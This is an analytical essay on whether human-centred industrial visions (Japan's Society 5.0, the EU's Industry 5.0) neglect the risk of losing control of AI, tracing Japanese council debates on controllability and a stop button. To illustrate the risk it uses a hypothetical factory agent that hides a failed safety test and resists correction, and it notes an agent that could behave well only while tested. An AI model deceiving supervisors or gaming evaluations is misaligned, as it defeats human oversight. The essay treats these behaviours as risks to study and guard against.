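Many proposed safeguards would miss the problem. In an opinion on AI, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, said companies should train workers to stop machines in an emergency (EESC, 2019). That training helps only if workers know there is an emergency. IndustriAll Europe, a trade union federation, warns that Industry 5.0 could bring job polarisation, wage disparities and more surveillance of workers, but the scheduling agent has caused none of these. An inspector who checked welfare, rights and human approval could still pass the factory.

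The company could prevent the failure by sending test results straight from the press to the supervisor, so that the agent could not filter them. Similarly, the two ministries recommend that companies keep logs and monitor AI periodically and objectively.

Such measures matter more as people withdraw from routine checks. Japan has been revising what it calls "analog" regulations, such as requirements that a person inspect something by eye or be present on site. Habuka reports for CSIS that by the end of May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 rules and official notices it had targeted. The reform made clear that AI may replace people in these tasks, but did not specify which AI systems are good enough or who is liable if one malfunctions. Habuka therefore calls for a way to evaluate the safety of such systems, which Japan's AISI has made a strategic goal.

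A defender of human-centred policy could answer that the factory is not human-centred, because deceiving workers about a danger offends their dignity. That is a fair judgement, but nobody can make it until someone discovers the deception. A government that measures welfare, legal compliance and human approval has not assigned anyone to look for it. This defence therefore works only where officials include correction in what they mean by "human-centred" and have someone check for it.

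### The objection that AI is only a tool

The strongest objection to this view comes from official descriptions of AI as a tool. Tools break and people misuse them, but a tool does not hide things from its owner or resist being switched off. If officials define AI as a tool, they have no word for a system that resists correction, and so may never plan for one.

The EESC's *A people-centred economy must remain the focus of the EU*, a statement in support of Industry 5.0, contrasts creative people with machines that "can only do what they are programmed to do". But nobody programmed the factory's agent to hide the failed test, just as nobody at Anthropic told Claude to send the police a false tip. An investigator who believed the statement would assume that someone had, look for a dishonest programmer, and perhaps leave the agent running.

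Japan's guidelines for business contain a similar difficulty. The two ministries want people to use AI "as a tool", but they also quote an international standard that defines an AI system as working towards goals "defined by humans" and an AI agent as acting "to achieve its own goals". The ministries' own definition of an agent mentions only "a specific goal" and leaves open whose goal it is.

Defenders can reply that calling AI a tool may be a demand about how it should be designed. In EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the committee's 2017 opinion on AI, rapporteur Catelijne Muller called for an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". This demand would be pointless if machines could never be anything else. A Dutch version of the opinion, EESC (2018), also listed superintelligence among eleven areas of concern,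 so the committee could evidently make this demand while worrying about a machine more capable than people.

On this reading, the factory's agent is a defective product of the kind the rule is meant to prevent, because it resists correction. Before selling it, the developer should have to show that it reports failures, stops when told to and accepts a change of goal.

An academic at the University of Tokyo posted racist comments and claimed that machine learning had produced them. According to an interview published by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, three machine-learning communities responded with a statement that machine learning is "nothing more than a tool" to assist human decisions. By calling it a tool, they were insisting that people are responsible for what they do with machines. That principle is useful for assigning blame, but it does not help anyone detect a machine that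 misleads its user.

The reply shows that people can call AI a tool and still worry about losing control of it. But a design requirement has little effect unless someone tests whether systems meet it and can keep those that fail off the market. The committee can only give advice, and Japan's guidelines for business carry no penalty. Even testing might not be enough, since an agent that recognised it was being tested could report every failure during the test and stop reporting them afterwards.

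### AI as a partner

The debate over tools leaves out the view of AI as a partner, which is common in Japan. Danit Gal's *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2019) placed Chinese, Japanese and South Korean attitudes to AI and robots on a spectrum from tool to partner. Gal found that South Korean policy rejected AI as a partner. In Japan, official principles were moving towards the tool end, while society "actively seeks and creates partner-like AI and robots".

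Heath (2020), summarising Gal's chapter, reports that Gal placed Japan in the partner range overall because of its academic thought, local practices and popular culture. Some owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held religious rites when theirs broke down, which Gal relates to the Shinto belief that spirits can dwell in objects. The companion robot Pepper has served as a Buddhist priest. Gal attributes the shift in official principles to a wish to stay in line with international discussion.

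Gal's finding is a problem for the view that human-centred visions protect human control, because a society that sees AI as a partner can be human-centred without placing people above machines. According to Habuka's 2025 report for CSIS, the EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems because it treats AI strictly as a human tool, whereas Japan is more accepting of a "horizontal relationship" between humans and AI and imposes no such special duty. This description of Japan is hard to reconcile with Krikke's account of AI as a service. A government might also find it harder to require an off switch for AI if citizens regard it as a companion.

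The finding also weakens the crowding-out view. A partner can have aims of its own, disagree and deceive, so people who imagine AI as a partner can already describe a system that resists correction. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asked future AI systems to follow its ethical rules themselves, which makes sense only if such systems could break them.

How far these attitudes shape policy is uncertain. Habuka offers the cultural explanation as an interpretation and does not test it. As background to Japan's approach, the lecture *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation* (Habuka, 2024) lists a severe shortage of workers and "no strong reason to regulate AI" before cultural friendliness. If Gal is right that international discussion pulled the official principles away from the popular picture of AI, culture did not determine those principles.

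In the factory, either picture could lead a supervisor to accept the agent's summary without checking it. The supervisor may see the agent as a trusted partner, or may assume that a tool could not have left anything out to meet its target. Sending the test result straight from the press to the supervisor would help in both cases.

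## The view that the labels matter little

A third view is that numbered visions have little effect on AI policy, good or bad. Ministries, companies and researchers already had plans, and they relabelled them when an official vision appeared. AI policy depends instead on competition between countries, ageing populations, security and pressure from abroad. Adopting a slogan would therefore not change whether a government takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

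Much of the support for this view comes from research on Industry 4.0 and its successors. The scholars were studying factories and managers, not AI safety.

### Policy talk and management fashion

Reischauer (2018), in *Industry 4.0 as policy-driven discourse to institutionalize innovation systems in manufacturing*, argued that calling Industry 4.0 a revolution does little to clarify what it is. Reischauer proposed seeing it as a discourse, or shared way of talking, that policymakers promote to build lasting ties between business, universities and politics.

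German leaders had an economic motive for promoting Industry 4.0. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, quotes Chancellor Angela Merkel's warning at Davos in 2015 that Germany must quickly connect industrial production to the internet, or the leading digital companies would take over that production. An originator of Society 5.0 similarly said in Hitachi's journal that the concept took shape while businesses such as Uber were disrupting existing industries.

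In *The Emergence and Rise of Industry 4.0*, Madsen (2019) examined the concept as a possible management fashion, an idea that managers collectively but temporarily believe is the best way forward. Consultants, software companies and conference organisers supply such ideas, and managers adopt them partly for fear of being left behind. Like other management fashions, Industry 4.0 had a catchy name, large promises and much room for interpretation, with more than 100 definitions in circulation. Madsen suggests that state research subsidies may have fuelled the rapid growth in academic articles about it. Madsen also reports that other scholars trace the story behind the name to the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, before anyone had used the name in public.

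Madsen concluded that Industry 4.0 had greatly changed how people talked, but that its effect on companies was unclear. There were few systematic studies of results, so this conclusion is weaker than a finding of no effect.

The numbers are part of these labels' appeal. According to *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 6.0* (2025), they borrow the logic of software versions, so each new stage sounds like an upgrade and leads people to expect another. The consulting firm Accenture instead sold "Industry X.0", a name without a fixed number that would go out of date. Academics published 43 works on Industry 6.0 in 2024, although no major government had adopted it and companies were still working on 4.0 and 5.0.

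The term Industry 5.0 was also in use before the European Commission adopted it. *Comparing the Evolutionary Trajectories of Industry 4.0 and 5.0* (2023) traces the name to the futurist Michael Rada, who used it on social media in the mid-2010s and mainly stressed sustainability. Other early writers used it for collaboration between people and robots. The large consultancies mostly stayed with Industry 4.0, perhaps because automation is easier to sell than resilience. *Industry 5.0 - a meaningful term or just EU marketing?*, an article from the German trade publisher Leuze, points out that the Commission had already pursued the green aims in its brief under the name of the Green Deal.

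### How a vague name wins agreement and money

Suppose a communications ministry wants faster networks, a health agency wants shared patient records and a robot maker wants customers. They might disagree over a detailed plan, but none has a reason to oppose a "super smart society", and each can describe its project as a step towards one. An official asking for money can then present the project as part of a goal the cabinet has already approved.

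Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, described how umbrella terms work in research policy, using nanotechnology and sustainability research as cases. An umbrella term begins as a fragile proposal to group several lines of research and connect them to a public concern. Scientists and policymakers use it to build coalitions and raise money, and its promise gives researchers some protected space to try new approaches. If the term catches on, funding schemes and research facilities grow up around it and make it hard to remove.

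Japanese government projects linked to Society 5.0 seem to have little in common apart from the name. For a review of the fifth basic plan, the Cabinet Office commissioned a search of project descriptions from fiscal years 2015 to 2018 for "Society 5.0" and related terms, which found 25 government projects that seemed clearly aimed at the vision. One was an economy ministry project on infrastructure for a data-driven society, which had started in 2009, seven years before the cabinet adopted Society 5.0. Others supported creators of entertainment content, teacher training, and pupils who struggle with basic skills.

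Society 5.0 is presented to the public just as broadly. In a September 2025 survey for the Cabinet Office, NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting (2026) asked 3,500 people which "Society 5.0-related services" they had used. The list included QR-code payment, online banking and personalised advertising.

The European Commission now presents Industry 5.0 as a contribution to its priorities for 2024 to 2029, including "a new era for European defence and security". Defence was not among the three aims of its 2021 brief. Researchers also use the name loosely. Farivar, Klarin and Kanani-moghadam (2026), in *Industry 5.0*, write that generative AI has accelerated the shift towards Industry 5.0, although the Commission's brief predates ChatGPT. Oeij, Lenaerts and colleagues (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Workforce Skills for Industry 5.0*, found that the concept was abstract and lacked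 practical detail, and that policy discussion was ahead of the data. They nevertheless set out to develop it further in a project called BRIDGES 5.0.

### Would another label have done as well?

If a label has no causal force, a government could replace it without changing its policy. This can't be tested directly for Japan, but the Cabinet Office's list of 25 projects allows a rough check. Only three started before 2016, and two of those were on the list for related terms such as "smart city". Renaming old projects therefore explains only a small part of the list. But the start dates don't show that Society 5.0 caused the other 22 projects, since a new project needs some heading and may carry out an old plan.

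Some decisions are harder to explain if the labels had no effect. In 2018 Japan's education ministry began funding research centres specifically to realise Society 5.0, with a budget of 700 million yen. The national agricultural research organisation planned to choose research topics in line with policy needs, and cited the early realisation of Society 5.0 as an example. Japan's Cabinet Office also presents the vision as the background to several goals of Moonshot, its programme for ambitious research. In Europe, projects under the research programme Horizon Europe carry the Industry 5.0 name, and Computer Weekly reported on a Commission official whose title was deputy head of Industry 5.0. An official with that title has a reason to keep the term in use, and this one had to explain it to a sceptical audience in Brussels.

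A label can also influence who gives advice. The Commission's community of practice for Industry 5.0 brings together companies, public authorities, universities, investors, and employers' and workers' organisations. They are well placed to discuss skills and production, but less likely to raise the problem of an AI system that evades its operators unless someone invites a specialist.

Rip and Voß describe how the label "information superhighway" outlasted failed projects. In the 1990s, government agencies and cities invested in projects under that label. They blamed failures on particular circumstances and invested in more projects, without reconsidering the promise. This resembles the lock-in that supporters of the crowding-out view expect. Rip and Voß also found that nanotechnology became an established field under one name, while sustainability research, with several competing names, became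 only partly established. The choice of name may have mattered, or the nanotechnologists may simply have agreed on more from the start.

Society 5.0 had limited reach. A review by Japan's Cabinet Office found that only 48 of 3,665 listed companies had mentioned the vision in their annual securities reports between 2016 and July 2019, though many more had mentioned its individual technologies. Four of 86 national universities referred to it in their annual plans, and about half of the prefectures and largest cities did so in their general plans. Some local governments were already using AI and robots to solve their own problems, regardless of national policy. Public awareness rose from 12.9 per cent in 2019 to 23.6 per cent in 2021, according to the Cabinet Office, and was 27.6 per cent in the 2025 survey, including people who had heard the name but did not know what it meant.

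People who think the labels matter little can accept that they affect research calls, committees and official vocabulary, but argue that these effects stop short of law. *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 6.0* draws a similar distinction between adopting a concept in words and changing what organisations do. The Commission's backing can spread a concept quickly without making it part of normal practice. A binding law also has to get past legislators, companies and trading partners, and a slogan does not change their interests.

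This reply is plausible for the EU, which regulates AI by statute. It is less convincing for Japan, where much of AI policy consists of guidelines, so the official vocabulary is a large part of the policy. Research funding can also limit later laws, because a regulator cannot require a test for loss of control that nobody has developed.

### Where the three views part

All three views could explain a Japanese document that praises Society 5.0 in its preamble and calls for controllable AI thirty pages later. The vision may have lowered the priority of control, made control easier to include, or had no effect on the rest of the document. Three questions distinguish these explanations.

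| Question | If visions crowd out concern | If visions leave room for it | If labels matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the vision come first and change later texts? | Yes. Drafters weaken or remove passages on control to fit the vision. | Yes. Drafters add passages on control and justify them by the vision. | The vision changes preambles and titles, while the measures follow other pressures. |
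| Do concerns absent from the vision stay absent from policy? | Mostly, or they appear without money or legal force. | No. Officials take them in as part of being human-centred. | Only until competition, an incident or foreign pressure brings them in. |
| When provisions on loss of control appear, where do they come from? | From outside the vision's institutions, and against resistance from within them. | From the vision's own councils and programmes. | From elsewhere, with little resistance because nobody is defending the vision. |

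Dates and drafts are the best evidence on whether a vision changed later texts. A vision cannot have shaped a policy that was complete before it, but coming later does not prove that a policy was influenced. The communications ministry's principle of controllability, for example, came after Society 5.0 but belonged to a separate vision. Successive drafts are more useful. If a sentence about control disappears after an official asks for closer alignment with the vision, that supports crowding out. If only the opening paragraph changes, the label was probably a wrapper. When a label fades, as it has in Japanese AI policy, it also helps to check whether the measures change with it.

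Budgets and comparisons between countries are the most relevant evidence on whether governments keep neglecting concerns that a vision leaves out. Word counts are a poor substitute, because a government can list "controllability" among its principles and assign nobody to work on it. A better measure is how much money and staff a government devotes to testing whether people can correct and stop AI systems, before and after it adopts a vision. These figures need a baseline from similar countries in the same years. If none of those countries was spending anything on the problem, Japan's failure to do so is little evidence about the effect of Society 5.0.

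Mohun Himmelweit and Lee offer a model for such comparisons in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*. They studied policy documents from Germany, England, South Korea and Japan, all of which expanded early childhood education and care later than other countries. They examined how far "coalition magnets", ideas ambiguous enough to attract groups with different interests, could explain differences between the four. A similar study of AI policy would compare countries with and without a numbered vision. It would have few cases, and those countries also differ in their AI industries, alliances and legal traditions, any of which might explain the result.

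Tracing the origin of a provision on loss of control requires drafting records, including minutes, membership lists, consultation responses and the earlier texts from which drafters borrowed. Wording that closely matches a G7 statement suggests a foreign origin, even if a committee on Society 5.0 published it. The publisher's name is weak evidence of origin, because officials in one of the vision's institutions may be acting on a request from an ally or a company. The records may also show whether anyone objected. Both the crowding-out view and the view that labels matter little predict that such provisions come from outside, but only the crowding-out view predicts that defenders of the vision will try to keep them out.

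## Society 5.0 in Japan's first AI strategies, 2016 to 2022

The Cabinet Office has published online near-verbatim minutes of the meetings at which an expert council wrote Japan's AI principles. The minutes show who proposed a sentence about human control and who removed it. They cover only one of the six documents that linked Society 5.0 to AI policy up to 2022.

### The label in six documents

The government wrote three AI strategies in little more than five years. Ichikawa (2025), in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, attributes the repeated rewriting to the structure of the Japanese state. Only the communications and economy ministries knew much about AI, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates strategy across government, relied on officials on short-term loan from those ministries. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe ordered the first strategy, but it did not go as planned because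 arrangements within government were inconsistent. A new advisory body wrote the second. The government kept Society 5.0 as its vision throughout these changes.

| Document | Who wrote it | What Society 5.0 does in it | Targets or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Basic Plan, January 2016 | The Cabinet Office's science council, for the cabinet | National goal | About 26 trillion yen of government research spending over five years |
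| AI Technology Strategy, March 2017 | Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council | Background | A roadmap for research and industrial use |
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, March 2019 | An expert council under the Cabinet Office | Purpose | None |
| AI Strategy 2019, June 2019 | AI Strategy Implementation Council | Purpose | Numbers of people to train in AI by 2025 |
| Sixth Basic Plan, March 2021 | The cabinet | Overall aim and chapter heading | 30 trillion yen of government research spending, 120 trillion with business |
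| AI Strategy 2022, April 2022 | New AI Strategy Study Council | Half of the purpose clause | Five strategic objectives |

The training targets are the most concrete policy on the list. Slides on the 2019 strategy in the Council of Europe's *Japanʼs AI Strategy and Society Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2020) give the numbers. All high-school graduates (about a million) and all 500,000 college graduates would learn the basics of AI and data science. Half of the college graduates would also learn to apply AI in their own subject, and 2,000 people would become experts. The same slides present the whole strategy as a way to create "Society 5.0 for SDGs", a reference to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. But Japan was short of workers, which was enough reason to teach students AI without a numbered vision, and one of its main public AI research centres had opened in April 2015,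 nine months before the cabinet adopted Society 5.0.

The sums in the two basic plans are a poor measure of support for Society 5.0 because they cover all of Japanese science, from space to agriculture. In the government's outline of the Sixth Basic Plan, AI is one item in a footnote listing the fields that have their own strategies. In the same outline, officials admitted that digitalisation had become an end in itself, that it had mostly made existing work more efficient, and that Japan's research standing had slipped. They kept the name Society 5.0 but redefined the vision and added the "traditional" Japanese values of trust and sharing.

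The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022) aims to help solve global problems by realising Society 5.0, and to offer a package of AI policies that will overcome Japan's own problems and make its industry more competitive. Removing the first aim is a rough test of what the term "Society 5.0" contributes. Most of the objectives would stay the same: protection against disasters, skilled people, competitive industry and international networks. Only the objective of building technology for a "sustainable society with diversity" depends on the values that the government had attached to Society 5.0 in 2019.

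Disaster is the main theme of AI Strategy 2022, which was published seven months before the release of ChatGPT. It discusses at length a great earthquake under Tokyo, an eruption of Mount Fuji, new pandemics and irreversible climate change, and criticises an "unbelievable delay" in digitisation that the coronavirus had exposed. Loss of control over AI would have fit among these crises, but the strategy treats AI as a means of rescue and discusses its dangers as questions of cybersecurity, fairness, transparency and responsible operation. It also covers AI governance in far less detail than other countries' strategies do.

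### Keidanren's part

Keidanren, the business federation, was well represented on the council that wrote the 2019 principles. Hiroaki Kitano, who ran Sony's computer science laboratory, was the council's vice-chair and also led Keidanren's task force on the use of AI. Eleven of the council's 25 members, not counting a lawyer, held posts in companies, including Hitachi, NEC, Toyota and Yahoo Japan. Kitano told the council that many of them also sat on the Keidanren task force.

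According to the minutes of the council's meeting on 6 November 2018, Kitano explained that the government's principles would deal with society and relations between states, while Keidanren would tell companies how to change. Keidanren published its AI strategy on 19 February 2019. Its best-known part was a five-level scale on which companies could place themselves. At level one, nobody in the firm understands AI and it leaves its computer systems entirely to contractors. At level five, the business runs on data in real time and all the staff understand AI.

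Kitano presented this strategy at the council's last meeting, nine days later, and explained the order of its topics. According to the minutes, Kitano said that AI has negative sides such as privacy problems, but that starting from those leads only to the conclusion "then let's give it up". The task force had therefore started from AI as a public good and from companies' duty to use it to the full for society. Nobody else in these records comes as close to stating the logic of crowding out. However, Kitano was describing Keidanren's paper, and the council went on to adopt a separate principle on privacy, the example Kitano gave.

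Kitano also described "Society 5.0 for SDGs" as a slogan that Keidanren had put forward. The government's account of the 2019 strategy uses the phrase, which suggests that the federation supplied some of the official vocabulary. Individual companies had less success in shaping the content. During the public consultation, one firm asked the council to protect trade secrets along with privacy, but members doubted that they had discussed the idea enough, and the final text omits it. Another comment led officials to soften a warning that AI cannot always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks. Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, objected that the warning was there to stop people from trusting AI beyond its abilities, and the council restored it.

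### Three values, seven principles and an "AI-ready" society

The *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* are based on three values. Dignity means people use AI as a tool to live richer lives, and society does not become over-dependent on it or use it to control behaviour. Diversity and inclusion means people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability means using AI to address inequality and environmental damage.

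Seven principles follow, and the council addressed them mainly to legislators and public authorities:

- **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe constitutional rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
- **Education and literacy:** everyone should have an equal chance to learn about AI, including its limits and biases.
- **Privacy:** the protection of personal data should match its sensitivity.
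- **Security:** society should weigh AI's benefits against its risks and should not depend on one or a few types of AI.
- **Fair competition:** no country or company should use a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly, and no country should use one to infringe another's sovereignty.
- **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** people should receive explanations suited to the situation.
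- **Innovation:** data should flow across borders, and the government should remove rules that stand in AI's way.

The principles on competition and innovation had no equivalent in the EU's draft ethics guidelines, and officials thought Japan could promote them abroad as its own. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, welcomed the line on sovereignty as a discreet message to China. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi, a council member, questioned the term "human-centric" in the title. He told a UNESCO forum in Morocco that putting humans at the centre had arguably caused so much damage to the surroundings, and proposed "human-oriented" instead.

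The council used the term "AI-ready society" for what Japan must become before it can have Society 5.0. It called for changes to people's skills, social systems, industry, research and governance. Schools would teach data science, for example, and organisations would store information in a form that AI can analyse. Wright's charge of ethics-washing draws on the term "AI-ready society", because it implies that society should adapt to AI. But the council also wrote that humans must keep setting the objectives and answering the question "What are we using AI for?" Its concern was bad purposes and careless use. None of the seven principles covers AI systems that pursue a purpose nobody chose.

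The communications ministry had got closer to that problem two years earlier, in draft guidelines for AI research and development.

| Communications ministry, 2017 | Nearest counterpart in the 2019 principles |
|---|---|
| Collaboration between AI systems | None, though the council wanted social systems to be interoperable |
| Transparency | Fairness, accountability and transparency |
| Controllability | None |
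| Safety | Partly security |
| Security | Security |
| Privacy | Privacy |
| Ethics | The value of dignity and the human-centric principle |
| Assistance to users | Human-centric principle |
| Accountability | Fairness, accountability and transparency |

On this comparison alone, it looks as though Society 5.0 arrived and controllability disappeared. The minutes tell a more complicated story.

### What became of controllability

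The communications ministry's interest in control came from its own vision of the future. Its slides on the "Wisdom Network Society" described four stages of development. AI systems first work alone, then link up and coordinate parts of society automatically. In the third stage the network extends human abilities, and in the fourth people and the network live side by side. Systems that adjust one another without human involvement raise a question about control, and the ministry's 2016 proposal to the G7 applied the controllability principle to "the AI network system" as a whole. The ministry published a fuller version on 28 July 2017, with its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). It now advised that developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems".

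The absence of controllability from the seven principles began with the Cabinet Office council's decision not to repeat this advice, which it had not rejected. In November 2018 the council's draft had one part for society and another for developers and users of AI. Susumu Hirano, a professor of policy studies, pointed out that the communications ministry's conference had already spent a year or two on the second part under Osamu Sudoh, who now chaired the council as well. Hirano suggested referring readers to that work and concentrating on society, which was new. Kitano agreed that going over the developers' principles again would be a waste of time.

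The November draft included examples of existing principles for developers, but the final 2019 text omits them. It asks developers and companies to adopt their own principles and favours a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". It no longer refers to the 2017 guidelines and does not mention controllability, which the government had earlier asked for.

Two other changes weakened the idea of human control within the seven principles themselves. In November, officials' summary of the human-centric principle included the idea that AI should not rule over people. The final text instead warns people against depending too much on AI and against using it to manipulate others. The November draft also gave people the right to judge AI's proposals for themselves. Kitano saw a difficulty with self-driving cars, which are useful because the passenger hands over the driving and would be dangerous if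 they waited for a person to approve each turn of the wheel. Takehiro Ohya, a legal scholar, answered that the decision to get into the car could count as the human judgement. Hiroshi Maruyama, of the AI company Preferred Networks, proposed replacing the reference to AI's proposals with "when using AI", and the final text uses almost the same words: "When using AI, people must judge and decide for themselves how to use it."

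This solved the problems of the car and of legal responsibility. It also moved human judgement to the start of the process, so a passenger who freely chooses to get in satisfies the principle even if the car can't be stopped.

The question of stopping AI systems came up at the council's last meeting, on 28 February 2019. The council had received 115 public comments. One, from the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association, asked that people be able to intervene where automation might go too far, depending on the technology's maturity and its effect on society. Officials drafted a sentence calling for designs that let people step in and judge. One of them, Takao Nitta, added that the EU's draft guidelines included something like a stop button for AI that malfunctions, and asked whether Japan should call for the same.

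Hori was reluctant to write this into the principles, despite having called controllability the most important guideline in 2016. Hori said that AI usually does better than people at avoiding aircraft collisions. Hiroshi Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, said that Europeans still believed AI was a tool they could fully control, whereas the council thought of it as something like an environment, with which people would cooperate. The Japan Medical Association's representative thought the sentence would be a step backwards. Kitano, the chair, argued that once AI had proved better than human judgement, insisting on human intervention meant accepting worse results and, in the end, deaths. Kitano had earlier suggested a milder version, a separate point about designs that allow intervention in some situations. Nobody took it up, and the council went back to the original wording.

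Kitano's argument is good against requiring a person to approve every decision, but it has little force against a stop button. An autopilot may avoid collisions better than any pilot and still need a stop button for when its sensors fail, and Nitta had asked about that case. The members treated the two as one proposal and rejected both.

Nobody in the exchange mentioned Society 5.0. The members talked about aircraft, medicine and Europe. The episode does fit one prediction of the crowding-out view, since the proposal came from outside the council and met resistance within it. There is also an indirect link to the vision. Kitano said the council had been looking further ahead, to AI that surpasses human judgement in some tasks, and the official description of Society 5.0 relies on such AI. Nakagawa's "environment" also resembles that description. But an AI researcher could hold both opinions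 without having heard of Society 5.0, and nothing in the minutes suggests that anyone removed the sentence to protect the vision. The minutes support the narrower conclusion that a safeguard was removed because of confidence in AI's accuracy, which most council members shared.

The controllability principle remained in the 2017 guidelines, which were available as voluntary advice until April 2024. The two ministries then combined them with later guidance for AI users and for companies, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024) ("Overview of the AI Guidelines for Business"). Controllability is now a point under "Safety" in the combined guidelines. In a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University suggests that it may be worth reviving the separate principle as AI becomes more autonomous. The 2019 principles are also due for re-examination.

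### How agile governance works

Agile governance was the most influential idea about regulation from this period. Maruyama asked for it at the November 2018 meeting, arguing that governance should be able to keep up with very fast-moving AI technology. Sudoh liked the phrase and thought it would make an impression at international conferences. The council left the word "agile" out of the final principles but kept much of the idea. It called for policy to be updated continually and for measures that rely on companies' initiative and technical means as well as on law.

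An economy ministry study group on "new governance models in Society 5.0" developed this into a theory in its *Governance Innovation* reports, the first of which appeared in 2020 with the subtitle "Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0". The reports argue that in Society 5.0, digital systems act directly on the physical world. These systems change constantly, because their makers update the software and AI learns from new data, and they connect to one another in ways that make their behaviour hard to predict. A law that prescribes each step a company must take will soon be out of date, and officials know less about the systems than the companies do. The reports therefore recommend that the law set goals, such as safety, and let companies choose the methods, but require them to explain what they have done. They add that the government should also revise the goals, since nobody can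 be sure they are right.

The study group took its name and mandate from Society 5.0, but little in its argument depends on that vision. The argument assumes that software is connected and changes quickly, and the World Economic Forum had already promoted "agile governance" in 2018 as part of a rival vision, the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

The ministry applied the method to AI in guidelines for companies in July 2021. Takuya Izumi, who led the drafting, described the aim at a Hitachi forum as managing risk while making the most of AI's positive impact, according to Hitachi Hyoron's *社会イノベーション事業におけるAIのガバナンスと倫理* ("AI governance and ethics in social innovation business"). An insurer makes a convenient example of the cycle. Shinichi Urakawa, of the insurance company Sompo Japan, had told the council that staff at first checked every decision the company's AI made. In simple cases the software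 became more accurate than the staff, so the company let it handle individual contracts and claims and had people check the algorithm instead. Suppose that an insurer like this one follows the ministry's method:

1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** The company works out which claims are simple and what a wrongful refusal would do to a customer.
2. **Set a goal.** It decides that the AI must wrongly refuse no more claims than its staff did.
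3. **Design the system.** This includes the software, a way for customers to appeal, and a team that checks a sample of decisions.
4. **Run it.** The company keeps records and tells customers that it uses AI.
5. **Evaluate.** The sample shows too many refusals after a flood, because the AI has seen few flood claims. The company returns to step 3, retrains the AI and sends flood claims to staff.
6. **Look again at the conditions.** Floods are becoming more common, so the company asks whether its goal is still the right one and goes back to step 1.

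The government is supposed to follow a similar cycle with its own rules, but in practice it moves slowly. The economy ministry's Nagano (2025), in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* ("Latest developments in AI governance measures"), calls the present guidelines for business a "living document" in the spirit of agile governance, with a new version about once or twice a year.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The method suits the insurer because the company can recover from its mistakes. Someone notices the refusals, the company can still change the software, and it can pay customers what it owes them. If any of these conditions fails, the cycle stops at step 5. Losing control of a system means, by definition, that people can no longer change it. If the system also hides what it is doing, nobody notices the mistakes. In the worst case, nobody is left to compensate.

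Repetition doesn't help, as an invented example shows. Suppose each round of use carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure. Over fifty rounds, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The first forty-nine rounds might all go well, and reviewers would find nothing to correct after each one and might recommend relaxing the checks. Halving the risk per round before the first use would reduce the total to about 22 per cent. Reviewing afterwards lowers the total only if smaller failures reveal the cause of the large one.

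Defenders of agile governance can reasonably answer that the cycle begins with an analysis of risk, not with an accident. If step 1 reveals a danger that a company could not recover from, the company can set a stricter goal or decide not to go ahead. Japan also does not rely on soft law alone. Ichikawa notes that the government considers binding rules in fields such as finance, driving and medicine, where a malfunction could threaten life and safety. Changes to safety law brought driverless vehicles onto public roads in 2020, and firms that use algorithms to trade shares at high speed must register and manage their risks. Fixed rules can also fail. A detailed AI statute written in 2019 would have regulated image recognition, and newer systems might have had no suitable rules until lawmakers amended it.

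Culture and law also limited the alternatives. Ichikawa explains that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about a future AI with general human abilities, and that the Japanese legal system makes it hard to regulate a danger before anyone has seen it. Companies usually follow official guidelines anyway, to protect their reputation and their relations with ministries. Ichikawa concedes that this works best for large companies and for unintended harm. Loss of control over AI would be unintended, so it is among the harms that soft law can address.

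The answer is convincing for cars. Engineers know how cars kill people, a ministry is responsible for them, and a vehicle cannot go on the road without permission. A general-purpose AI system belongs to no single sector, and before 2023 no Japanese authority had to approve one before its release. Everything therefore depended on step 1, which the company carried out itself, under guidelines without penalties, for a kind of failure it had never experienced. Agile governance could include a firm rule at that step, such as requiring developers to show, before anyone uses a system, that people can stop it. In February 2019 the council had such an idea in front of it, a stop button, but left it out.

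## Frontier AI risk in Japanese policy since 2023

Between 2023 and 2026 the Japanese government began to write about the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and almost stopped writing about Society 5.0. The concern first appeared in an international code that Japan sponsored while Society 5.0 was still its official aim, and loss of control is still missing from the AI plans that no longer use the label. Both facts weigh against the crowding-out view, on which the retreat of Society 5.0 could have made room for concern about frontier AI.

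### How the label faded

On 27 March 2026 the cabinet adopted the Seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which covers the five years to March 2031. The sixth plan had made Society 5.0 its overall aim and put the name in a chapter heading. The seventh uses the name once in 72 pages, on page 10, where officials describe the country Japan should become "while keeping the existing Society 5.0 in mind" and allowing for the changes of the past five years. A January 2026 draft had already reduced the vision to this role, and the cabinet did not restore it.

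The rest of that sentence is about a "strong economy" that can solve social problems, and about turning Japan's reputation for trust and order into a competitive advantage. Officials then define the future society in two points. The first is lasting growth that pays for more research, with national security assured. The second is a life of health, purpose and well-being for each person, which closely follows the 2021 definition of Society 5.0. In a passage on smart cities, officials also repeat the method and aim of Society 5.0 without using the name. They promise to build digital twins from public and private data and connect them with AI to bring about a "human-centred society".

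The seventh plan also explains why growth and security now take priority. Japan has fallen from fourth to thirteenth in the world for highly cited scientific papers. Venture capital investment in Japan was about 1 trillion yen in 2025, compared with about 43 trillion in the United States. Officials describe advanced technology as the front line of competition between states and devote a chapter to combining science policy with national security.

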